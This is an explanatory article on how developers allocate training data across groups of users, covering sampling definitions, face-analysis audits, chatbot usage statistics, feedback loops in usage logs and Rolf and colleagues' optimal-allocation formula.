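# Sampling training data to match a model's users, and what it costs

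## Why training data often does not match a model's users

An artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from training data, such as web pages for a chatbot, labelled photographs for an image classifier, or recordings with transcripts for a speech recogniser. Developers have mostly gathered this data where it was cheap to gather, and the people who appear in it are often not the people who later use the model. Developers can instead collect data that matches the users, but each example then costs more, sometimes far more, so the choice involves both fairness and cost.

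The target population is everyone a model should serve, including people who do not use it yet. Developers divide it into groups, for example by language, region, age or skin tone. A group's population share is its fraction of the target population, and its allocation is its fraction of the training examples. If a language has 10% of a model's intended users but supplies 0.1% of its training text, its allocation is a hundred times smaller than its population share.

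### How a model learns, and why rare cases suffer

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next fragment of the text. After enough rounds, the parameters reach values that make the average error over the training examples low.

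A model trained to minimise average error can serve a small group badly. If the group supplies 1% of the examples, its errors carry about 1% of the weight, and a small improvement on the other 99% can outweigh a large failure on the group. Having few examples is also a problem in itself, because a speech recogniser trained on only four people from a valley may learn those speakers' habits and miss the valley's accent. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which random sampling does not solve this. Pregnant people might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 60, so even a perfect random sample would include few of them.

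A model can still do well on a group with few training examples, because much of what it learns from one group carries over to others. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) describes a group's error as the sum of three parts: one that shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, one that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever groups the examples come from, and a floor that more data of the same kind does not lower. A model's learning curve, which relates its accuracy to the number of training examples, tends to be steep at first and then flat. The hundred-thousandth example from a well-covered group may therefore add almost nothing, when the thousandth from a scarce group would still add a good deal.

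Language models show both the penalty and the carry-over. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models now some generations old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and found that accuracy rose with the amount of data available in a language and was lowest in Wolof. Yet Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Newer models have closed much of the gap. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores relative to English for four recent Claude models, and in Yoruba they range from 87.0% to 98.5%. An older Anthropic table, covering earlier models, gives Yoruba scores from 46.1% to 78.9%. The older test used professionally translated English exam questions rather than the questions Yoruba speakers want to ask. Still, thin data does not make recent models useless in a language of Yoruba's size. The penalty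 is now largest in the weaker models, and probably in languages with much less text than Yoruba.

### Crawled, open and targeted data

Most text for language models starts as crawled data, which is text, images or sound that a program has copied automatically from public web pages. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been collecting web pages since 2008. According to its *About* page, it has about 18 staff and runs roughly one crawl a month. A typical crawl contains more than two billion pages, all free to download. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023. Developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least 64% of them.

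Web crawling is cheap per example because nobody recruits, questions or pays the writers, and once the crawler exists, each additional page costs next to nothing. A developer still pays to filter and store the material, but spreads that expense over billions of pages. Open data, meaning datasets that others have already collected and released for reuse, is cheap because somebody else has paid to collect it. With both sources, the developer gives up control over who the data comes from. Whoever downloads a dataset inherits the earlier collector's choice of people, often made for a quite different purpose.

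Targeted collection means gathering new data from chosen groups, usually by recruiting people. The developer decides who takes part and what they do, and pays for every recording, photograph or paragraph.

The mix of languages in crawled data can differ greatly from the mix that people speak. *AfirkaLLM Part 1*, an October 2026 post by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that is building a corpus for African languages, reports that only 0.057% of the pages in the Common Crawl archive are in an African language. This figure depends on automatic labels that recognise only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and many Africans write online in English, French or Arabic. But no plausible correction would bring it close to the share of the world's people who speak an African language at home.

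Training data can fail to match a model's users even when nothing goes wrong in the crawling. Common Crawl's software gives priority to pages near the well-connected core of the web, which probably works against small sites in small languages. But even a perfect sample of the web would represent what people have put online, rather than the model's users. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, makes the general point that a sample can represent one population perfectly and still give a developer no information about how the model will perform in another.

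### Three meanings of "representative"

The obvious remedy is to ask for representative data, but people have long meant different things by "representative". According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed in 1895 to survey a small part of a population instead of the whole. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the country, and some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Many people still picture a representative sample as a miniature. In machine learning, this is called proportional sampling, where each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population.

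Others use "representative" to mean equal sampling, with the same number of examples from every group, however small. Chasalow and Levy trace this use to work on face datasets, where researchers wrote of "user-representative" sets with equal representation of each subgroup. People often fail to distinguish equal sampling from the idea behind it, which is that each group should have enough data for the model to be equally accurate on all of them.

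In an invented example, a developer is building a speech recogniser for a region where 90% of people have a northern accent and 10% a southern one, and the budget covers 10,000 recordings. Suppose that quadrupling a group's recordings halves the model's error on that group, and that southern speech varies more from village to village, so the same number of recordings leaves twice the error. With *n* recordings from a group, the error is 300/√*n* per cent for northerners and 600/√*n* per cent for southerners. For simplicity, the example assumes that recordings of one accent don't reduce the error on the other.

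| Meaning of "representative" | Northern recordings | Southern recordings | Northern error | Southern error | Average error over the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| Equal sampling | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Enough data for equal accuracy | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Sampling in proportion to the region's population gives southerners six times the error rate of northerners. Equal sampling more than halves the southern error rate and raises the northern rate by about one percentage point, so the average barely changes. Equal accuracy requires four southern recordings for every northern one, and on this budget the developer achieves it mainly by making the model less accurate for northerners. To achieve it without hurting northerners, the developer could keep the 9,000 northern recordings and use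 36,000 southern ones, which would bring the southern error rate down to the same 3.2%. If every recording costs the same, this would take four and a half times the original budget.

The exact figures depend on the curves, which nobody knows beforehand in practice. If southern speech were the easier kind, or if the model learned a lot about it from northern speech, equal accuracy might need fewer southern recordings than northern ones. Outside this example, too, equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) reports that the Pew Research Center trained a set of models to identify gender in images, each on equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and that every one was at least somewhat more accurate on one gender than on the other.

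Dataset builders use "representative" in all these senses, and occasionally in no definite sense, so a reader learns very little from the word alone. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish "reflection", where a sample is a miniature of the population with the same proportions, from "coverage", where it includes the population's variety whatever the proportions. They read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. About 61% used some notion of coverage and 14% used the miniature, with some papers using more than one notion. Ten papers called their data representative without justification.

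### The face-analysis audits of 2018 and 2019

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made many developers take the problem seriously. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers treated the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker.

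Overall, the products got 87.9% to 93.7% of faces right, but darker-skinned women, who were 21.3% of the people in the test, accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. For every product, their error rate was the worst-group error, which is the error rate of the group for which a model does worst. An overall score can hide this error almost completely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where high overall accuracy can mask a model's consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer.

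| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Thin training data was a reasonable guess at the cause, but the companies had not disclosed what they trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru could test a rival explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits had consistent pose and lighting and included people of many skin types, and found the same pattern. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) pointed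 out that such audits had measured the unequal errors without investigating their causes.

The companies updated their products before the causes of the errors were established. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training and test datasets, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. It reported error rates up to 20 times lower for people with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test on the parliamentary portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Errors on lighter-skinned men, already rare, had not increased. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

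This is good evidence that companies could shrink the gaps quickly once they tried. People often cite it as proof that targeted collection works, and Rolf and colleagues also describe companies selectively collecting more data in response. The evidence for the effect of data alone is weaker, because Microsoft changed its datasets and its classifier together and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

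### Better-matched data or more data

Companies the size of Microsoft and IBM could afford to keep their existing training data and add to it. A developer with a fixed budget usually has to settle for fewer examples, because better-matched data costs more per example.

Suppose a budget covers either 100,000 readily available examples or 10,000 from recruited members of the target population. Which is the better purchase depends on the effective sample size of the cheaper data, which is the number of perfectly matched examples that would be equally informative. If the 100,000 examples are worth 4,000 matched ones, the developer would do better to recruit. If they are worth 40,000, the matched dataset will produce a worse model, even for the target population.

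A developer can compromise by buying mostly cheap data and adding a small targeted sample for the groups it misses. Reweighting, which makes examples from scarce groups count for more in training, requires no new collection, but the model still has only those few examples to learn from. The effective sample size also depends on the model. A model that carries over more of what it learns from English to Yoruba gets more out of the same English text, which changes how much it is worth paying for Yoruba recordings or prose.

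## Deciding whom the data should represent

A developer choosing between Yoruba recordings and more English text must first know how many Yoruba speakers the model is for and what they will use it for. The developer names the intended users, chooses which groups to count, estimates each group's share of the population, lists what each group needs the model to do, and decides how much weight to give each group's accuracy. Early mistakes are hard to repair, because recruiters can fill every quota and still miss people whose group was never listed.

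### Intended users and groups

A useful description of the intended users, such as "adults in Ghana who own any kind of phone," is specific enough that two people would agree on whom it includes. "Everyone who might benefit" is too vague. Changing "any kind of phone" to "a smartphone" would exclude people with basic phones before sampling starts, and they are probably older and poorer than smartphone owners.

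A group is worth counting separately if the model may do worse on it and more data from that group would help. Skin tone matters for a camera but not for a speech recogniser, where accent, age and background noise matter. The developer also needs some way to tell who belongs to a group. OpenAI, for instance, does not collect its users' gender. According to its *Signals individual data* (2026), the company estimates gender from first names and leaves out names that are not typically masculine or feminine. Privacy law also limits which sensitive attributes a developer may record.

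### Census figures, market plans and usage logs

A census is the natural starting point for estimating population shares because it counts people whether or not they use the model. But most countries hold one only every ten years or so, and its questions rarely match a model's weak points. For example, it may record that someone speaks Arabic but not which dialect. A market plan, which is a company's forecast of where it will find customers, is closer to what the developer intends, but it tends to favour people with money. Usage logs, the records of what people have sent to a model, are current, and the developer already has them. Unlike a census, they show what people ask for, but they leave out people who haven't used the model.

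A developer can learn more by comparing usage logs with population data. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the Claude chatbot, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. In the third edition, the United States had 21.6% of all use, and a country with 1% higher income per person tended to have a ratio about 0.7% higher. A developer can calculate the same ratio for any group that appears in both a census and the logs, which shows whether the group is underrepresented but not why.

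Developers without their own logs can use published estimates. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used anonymised data from Microsoft's software to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies, adjusting for device access. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* draws on web traffic instead, so it does not depend on any chatbot company's records. Public collections of chats are easier to study in detail, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that they skew towards casual use.

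### What studies of chatbot use have found

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted OpenAI's chatbot by July 2025. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but the gap closed quickly. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 37% of users with classifiable names had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52% did in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Gizmodo noted that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work.

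OpenAI now updates such figures regularly under the name Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files of the October 2026 release. For that release, a language model sorted a million messages a month from adult users.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
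| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

ChatGPT's users have come to resemble adults in general more closely, but older people are still underrepresented. About 10% of people worldwide are 65 or older, but they send fewer than 3% of messages. The fall in programming is harder to interpret because the data excludes Codex, OpenAI's separate coding tool, and some programmers may have switched tools even though their needs stayed the same.

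According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The worldwide balance between men and women also doesn't hold in every country. Users with feminine names send clearly more of the messages in Brazil and Poland, while users with masculine names send most of them in Pakistan and Mali.

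Claude's users look quite different. For the newest edition of its Economic Index, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Only 12% of these people were women, and about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Anthropic invited users at random, but people chose whether to answer and the analysis dropped infrequent users, so women's share of all Claude users may well be higher. The 30% in computing is close to that field's share of Claude use.

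The two companies' figures also show different geographic trends. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% three months earlier. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) described countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania as catching up with the early adopters in the second quarter of the year. A new developer who assumed that either company's logs represented chatbot users in general could therefore plan for the wrong people.

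### Why logs mislead

Suppose a chatbot is meant for a million people, 100,000 of whom speak the smaller of two languages. The first version works badly in that language, so only 9% of its speakers use the chatbot, compared with 49% of everyone else. The logs then contain 9,000 speakers of the smaller language and 441,000 speakers of the larger one, so the smaller group is 2% of logged users, although it is 10% of the people the chatbot is meant for.

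The developer has a budget for 10,000 new training examples and can match them either to the logs or to the intended users. Suppose that, as with southern speech in the accent example, a model trained on *n* examples in a language has an error of 600/√*n* per cent in that language, and that examples in one language do not reduce the error in the other.

| Allocation | Examples in the smaller language | Error in the smaller language | Error in the larger language | Average error, intended users | Average error, logged users |
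|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the logs | 200 | 42.4% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Matched to the intended users | 1,000 | 19.0% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

With 200 examples, the model gets more than 40% of its answers wrong in the smaller language. Its speakers then have little reason to start using the chatbot, so they again make up about 2% of the next logs. A developer who trusts those logs can neglect the smaller language without deciding to, by again buying only about 200 examples.

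Matching the data to the intended users cuts the error in the smaller language by more than half and raises it in the other by a quarter of a percentage point. On these assumptions, even the people already in the logs do slightly better on average than if the data copied their proportions, because extra examples help far more in the language that has few.

One round of better data may not end the loop. Suppose the improved model attracts 25% of the smaller language's speakers, so that they make up 25,000 of 466,000 users, or 5.4%. If the developer takes this as a success and goes back to matching the logs, only about 540 of the next 10,000 examples will be in the smaller language, and a model trained on those would have an error of 26%, up from 19%.

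Counting messages instead of users can make the distortion worse. If speakers of the smaller language are 2% of users but each sends half as many messages as other users, they account for about 1% of messages. People may also switch languages to get better answers. OpenAI classifies users by the language of most of their messages, so a Wolof speaker who writes to ChatGPT mostly in French for this reason counts as a French-language user.

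A developer who knows the true shares can correct the proportions by counting each logged speaker of the smaller language five times. But those 9,000 people kept using a bad model, so they may be bilingual, unusually determined, or employed in technical jobs. Counting them five times also gives any unusual habits five times the weight. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias in its comparison of long-standing and newer users, since it can no longer observe people who gave up on Claude. It also notes that early adopters with technical uses still dominate in poorer countries. The Signals data leaves out people who have deleted their ChatGPT accounts, presumably including some of the least satisfied.

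It is less clear how much of the real gap in use comes from poor service. In countries where the main languages have little online text, adoption is 20% lower than demographics, income and internet access would predict, according to research cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). This is consistent with the loop but does not prove it, since these countries may differ in other ways, and the shortfall is much smaller than in the example. Lack of access keeps far more people away. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection, and better training data will not bring them into the logs.

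Languages can also escape the loop. Among languages with at least a million ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. They started from low shares, and OpenAI does not explain the growth. Models could have improved in these three languages without much new data in them, by carrying over more of what they learned from other languages.

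### Demographics and needs

A developer who knew the exact population shares would still not know what data to collect. Two 30-year-old men in Accra, for example, might use a chatbot in different ways. One uses a laptop to type questions in English about spreadsheets. The other is blind and speaks to the chatbot in Twi, on a cheap phone beside a busy road. A quota by country, age and gender treats them as interchangeable, although the second man needs a model trained on noisy Twi speech and on answers that make sense when a phone reads them aloud.

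Demographics give some information about what users need. Anthropic found that the share of sessions in which users hand over a whole task to Claude is 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after accounting for occupation. That is a third of a standard deviation. If both distributions were bell-shaped, about 63% of women would fall below the men's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Recruiting women would therefore be a weak way to collect examples of people working through a task step by step with a chatbot, and the developer would do better to ask recruits for that kind of task directly. A speech recogniser is different because its training data has to contain women's voices, which no choice of task can supply.

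Needs also vary by place. In the third edition of Anthropic's index, people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. A developer could base a list of tasks on OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Such a list goes out of date quickly. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT in July 2024, but practical guidance had overtaken it by March 2025.

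Interviews can uncover needs that no log records, such as a task someone tried once and abandoned. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but the company invited only people who already used Claude. To learn what non-users need, a developer has to find them and ask. The Coalition on Digital Impact, a group that promotes a multilingual internet, takes the opposite approach in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*. Language communities decide whether they want online search, translation or something more advanced, and then work out what data each tool requires. One of the framework's findings is that "translation is not representation", because a model can translate a language without having much information about the lives of the people who speak it.

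### Coarse groups and crossed groups

A broad group's score can hide poor results for part of the group, such as speakers of a mountain accent, just as an overall score can hide poor results for a whole group. Broad groups also give recruiters too much freedom. Arabic, for example, is one of the three leading non-English languages on ChatGPT. A recruiter could fill a quota for "Arabic speakers" entirely in Cairo, even though a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to follow each other's everyday speech.

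One solution is to divide people more finely and cross the divisions, such as by counting older rural women separately from other older women and other rural women, but this multiplies the number of groups. Ten languages, five age bands, two genders and three kinds of device make 300 combinations. If the developer divides 10,000 recordings equally, each combination gets about 33. Adding five types of task raises the total to 1,500 combinations, with fewer than seven recordings each.

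Proportional sampling can leave very few recordings from people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose 2% of the target population speak a certain language, 10% are over 65, 50% are men and 20% have the oldest kind of phone. If these traits are unrelated, a proportional sample of 10,000 recordings will include about two from men over 65 who speak that language and own such a phone.

Small groups are also hard to test. If a speech recogniser gets 7 of a group's 33 test recordings wrong, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 38%, so the developer can't tell whether there is a problem. Outsiders may have no figures at all, since OpenAI (2026) withholds Signals data on small groups to protect privacy.

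Setting quotas for each trait separately is more practical, since the example then needs 20 quotas instead of 300. But a sample can meet all of them and still have gaps. For example, half the recruits can be women and a tenth can be over 65, and all of those over 65 can be women. Shahbazi and colleagues similarly note that pregnant people may be unevenly spread across ages even in a sample balanced by age, because fewer of them are over 40. The developer can add crossed quotas for the few combinations likely to cause trouble. The best-known case is darker-skinned women in face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure error rates for this group only because they had crossed skin type with gender.

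### How much each group's accuracy counts

A developer who counts every person equally weights each group by its share of the population, but there can be good reasons to choose other weights. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects deforestation in satellite images. A developer might give extra weight to a country whose regulators can act on the results, or to one that earlier research neglected, even if the model is no less accurate there than elsewhere.

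Cai and colleagues are more cautious about rewarding equality for its own sake. In their example, one allocation gives three groups performance scores of 1, 1 and 1, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. All three groups are better off under the second, but a developer who penalises inequality heavily enough will choose the first. They suggest instead giving more weight to improvements for groups with low performance, while always counting an improvement for everyone as progress.

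### Current users, intended users or everyone affected

All these decisions depend on whose interests the developer means to serve, and people disagree about that. Those who favour current users can point out that the developer has records of what these users ask for, but must predict who the intended users will be and what they will ask. Current users often pay for the model, and it becomes less accurate for them when the budget goes to data for other people. If those other people don't use the model because of its price or because they lack an internet connection, training data in their language won't help them for years. User bases also broaden as products spread, as ChatGPT's has, and the logs then include the new users' requests.

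The main argument for matching intended users is the loop described above. Logs cannot show demand for something that does not yet work, so a developer who waits for evidence of demand may wait indefinitely. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, argues in a Microsoft article that language "determines whether technology actually empowers communities or leaves them out". The weakness is that the developer decides who the intended users are. A company that plans to serve only wealthy customers can match its intended users perfectly and ignore everyone else.

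Others would include everyone whom the model affects. Border guards use a face recogniser, but travellers miss their flights when it fails. Government agencies and environmental groups would use the deforestation model, while the people who live in or near the forests might never hear of it. People harmed by a model's errors have a strong claim to accuracy, and unlike dissatisfied customers they cannot switch to another product. But it is hard to know where to stop, since a general chatbot affects anyone who receives an email that it helped to write.

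Much of the dispute over whom the data should represent can be settled by asking whose faces, voices or words the model will process. If guards use a face recogniser on travellers, its training images have to cover travellers, whoever the guards are. A chatbot processes mostly its users' words, so the intended users are the better target, and the logs are better used as evidence about tasks than to set the proportions of the training data. More data from people who are affected by a model but supply no input would often do little for accuracy. They would gain more from a say in which errors the developer treats as serious.

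## Dividing a fixed number of samples among groups

After deciding which groups to count and how much each group's accuracy matters, a developer must choose how many training examples to take from each. We assume for now that every example costs the same, so a budget is a number of examples.

### Neyman's rule for surveys

Rolf and colleagues trace the problem of dividing a fixed number of samples among groups back to at least 1934, when the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for stratified surveys. In these surveys, a researcher divides the population into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose the researcher wants to estimate a country's average income from a fixed number of interviews. The estimate is most precise when the number of interviews in each group is proportional to the group's share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of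 its members' incomes, a measure of how much those incomes differ.

For example, suppose 10% of households own a business, and their incomes vary nine times as much as other households' incomes. Multiplying each group's share of households by its relative variation gives 0.1 × 9 and 0.9 × 1, which are equal, so business owners should get half the interviews. If incomes varied equally in both groups, business owners should get only 10%, which is proportional sampling. Under Neyman's rule, a group's small size is therefore not a reason to give it more than its population share, though it usually is in training data.

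### A formula for each group's error

Rolf and colleagues' three-part description of a group's error, which section one gave in words, can be written as a formula:

error ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

- *m* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the total number from all groups.
- σ² is the group's error constant. It sets the size of the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
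- *p* sets how quickly those examples reduce it. When *p* = 1, twice as many examples halve this part of the error, and when *p* = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.
- τ² and *q* do the same for the part of the error that shrinks as the whole dataset grows.
- δ is the floor under the error.

Each group has its own σ², τ² and δ, while *p* and *q* are the same for every group. The formula is meant to apply only to groups with some minimum number of examples.

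If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' examples don't help, so τ is zero. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the task, σ is zero and only the total number of samples matters. Most cases lie in between. Suppose a model predicts house prices in two cities, where an extra room adds the same amount in both but one city is more expensive overall. The model can learn what a room is worth from sales in either city, but it can learn a city's general price level only from that city's sales. The accent example used a simple version of the formula, with *p* = 0.5, error constants of 300 for northerners and 600 for southerners, and no second or third part.

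### The allocation with the lowest average error

Suppose the developer wants the lowest average error over the whole population. The second and third parts of the formula stay the same however the developer divides the examples, so only the first part matters. One more example from a group lowers that group's error by about pσ²/m^(p+1). It lowers the population's average error by this amount multiplied by γ, the group's population share. If the gain is bigger in one group than in another, the developer can lower the average by moving an example to the group with the bigger gain. At the best allocation no such move helps, so the gains are equal, which means that m^(p+1) is proportional to γσ². This gives the rule that Rolf and colleagues derive:

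allocation is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

To turn the results into fractions of the dataset, the developer divides each one by their sum.

A group with 10% of the population and the same error constant as the other 90% should get 25% of the data when *p* = 1, because the exponent is then 1/2 and the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are in the ratio 1 to 3. When *p* = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3 and the small group should get about 19%. The table gives the best allocation for other group sizes, again with two groups and equal error constants.

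| Population share of the smaller group | Best allocation, *p* = 1 | Best allocation, *p* = 0.5 | Best allocation, *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 25% | 37% | 32% | 29% |

Over-sampling a minority can therefore make a model better for the population as a whole, because extra examples from the majority reduce its error so little. With proportional sampling of 10,000 examples, the 10% group has 1,000 and the majority has 9,000. When *p* = 1, an extra minority example reduces the minority's error 81 times as much as an extra majority example reduces the majority's. The majority has nine times as many people, so the minority example reduces the population's average error nine times as much. This advantage shrinks as the developer replaces majority examples with minority ones, and it disappears when the minority has 2,500.

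Compared with proportional sampling, giving the minority 25% of the data cuts the first part of its error by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%. The population average of this part falls by 20%. When *p* = 0.5, the best allocation cuts the minority's by 27% and raises the majority's by 5%, but the average falls by only 3%. So when learning curves are slow, over-sampling the minority mostly shifts error from the minority to the majority.

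Neyman's rule gives a different answer because it is meant for surveys, where the researcher wants one number, the national average. An error about a group with 10% of the population shifts that average by only a tenth as much. Neyman's rule minimises the average squared error, so the group's squared error gets a weight of one hundredth. A model has to be right about each person, so the group's errors get a weight of one tenth, and small groups count for more than they do in a survey.

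When error constants are equal, any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share, and larger groups sometimes should too. If four groups have 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population and *p* = 1, the 30% group should get about 35% of the data. When error constants differ, a small group should sometimes get less than its share. For example, when *p* = 1, a 10% group should get less than 10% of the data if its error constant is less than a ninth of the majority's.

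In the accent example, southern speech has twice the error constant of northern speech, and the best allocation is about 2,700 southern recordings out of 10,000. The error is then 11.5% for southerners, 3.5% for northerners and 4.3% on average. Proportional and equal sampling both gave an average of 4.7%.

The total number of examples does not appear in the rule, so a developer who doubles it can keep the same proportions. This requires *p* to be the same for every group, but in the experiments *p* often differed between groups.

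### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five existing datasets, each divided into two groups. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the first group's share from 0% to 100%, repeating each training run ten times.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | First group and its assumed population share | Second group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
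| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing in a picture moves by air or land | Animals, 10% | Vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over, 43% | Younger patients | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | The star rating that goes with a book review | History books, 38% | Fantasy books | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns an online course certificate | Students with at most secondary education, 16% | Students with more education | 3,897 |
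| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | Women, 50% | Men | 10,771 |

Average error over the population hardly changed across the middle range of allocations, but it could rise sharply when one group was nearly absent from the training data. It climbed steeply on CIFAR-4 when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training pictures, and on the skin images when older patients supplied less than 20%. Extreme allocations raised error less on the other three datasets, but the best allocation still included examples from both groups.

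The errors of the separate groups could change considerably while the average error stayed nearly the same. A developer can therefore choose from a fairly wide range of allocations and pick one that helps the worse-off group while barely raising the average. For the same reason, avoiding extreme allocations matters more than finding the exact optimum.

The fitted curves differed a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-4, pictures of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals, and vice versa. The estimates of *p* were about 0.5, so cutting the number of animal pictures to a tenth would roughly triple the error on animals. On the other four datasets, every estimate of *p* was 0.21 or lower. If those estimates are right, the *p* = 0.2 column of the table above is more realistic than the *p* = 1 column, and a 10% group needs only modest over-sampling. On Adult, the estimate of *p* was 0.018 for women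 and 0.21 for men, but the rule assumes that *p* is the same for both groups. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different values can fit the same results, so these numbers are rough.

Adding data from a group can also make a model worse, which the formula assumes never happens. In the full collection of skin images, a study called SONIC supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving them out shrank the training set by more than 40% but improved the model's performance on images from the other studies. The chance that it scored a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

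### Reweighting and worst-group training

A developer who cannot collect new data can reweight the existing examples. Usually, each example's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the training data. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the examples, each of its examples gets a weight of 10. On average this gives the group influence in proportion to its population share, but it also makes training less stable, because any mislabelled example in the group gets the same extra weight.

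Worst-group training minimises the error on whichever group the model currently does worst on, rather than the average error. Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimisation.

Rolf and colleagues compared reweighting and worst-group training with ordinary training. They could use worst-group training only on the two image datasets, because their version of it did not suit the simpler models used for the other three. On the images, it reduced the groups' errors more than reweighting did. It sometimes lowered the population's average error as well, for example when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images. Reweighting made little difference on Mooc and Adult, and it worsened the predictions on Goodreads.

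Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and their benefit shrank as the allocation approached the best one. Neither helped as much as dividing the dataset well. Much of their value therefore seems to come from making up for a poor allocation.

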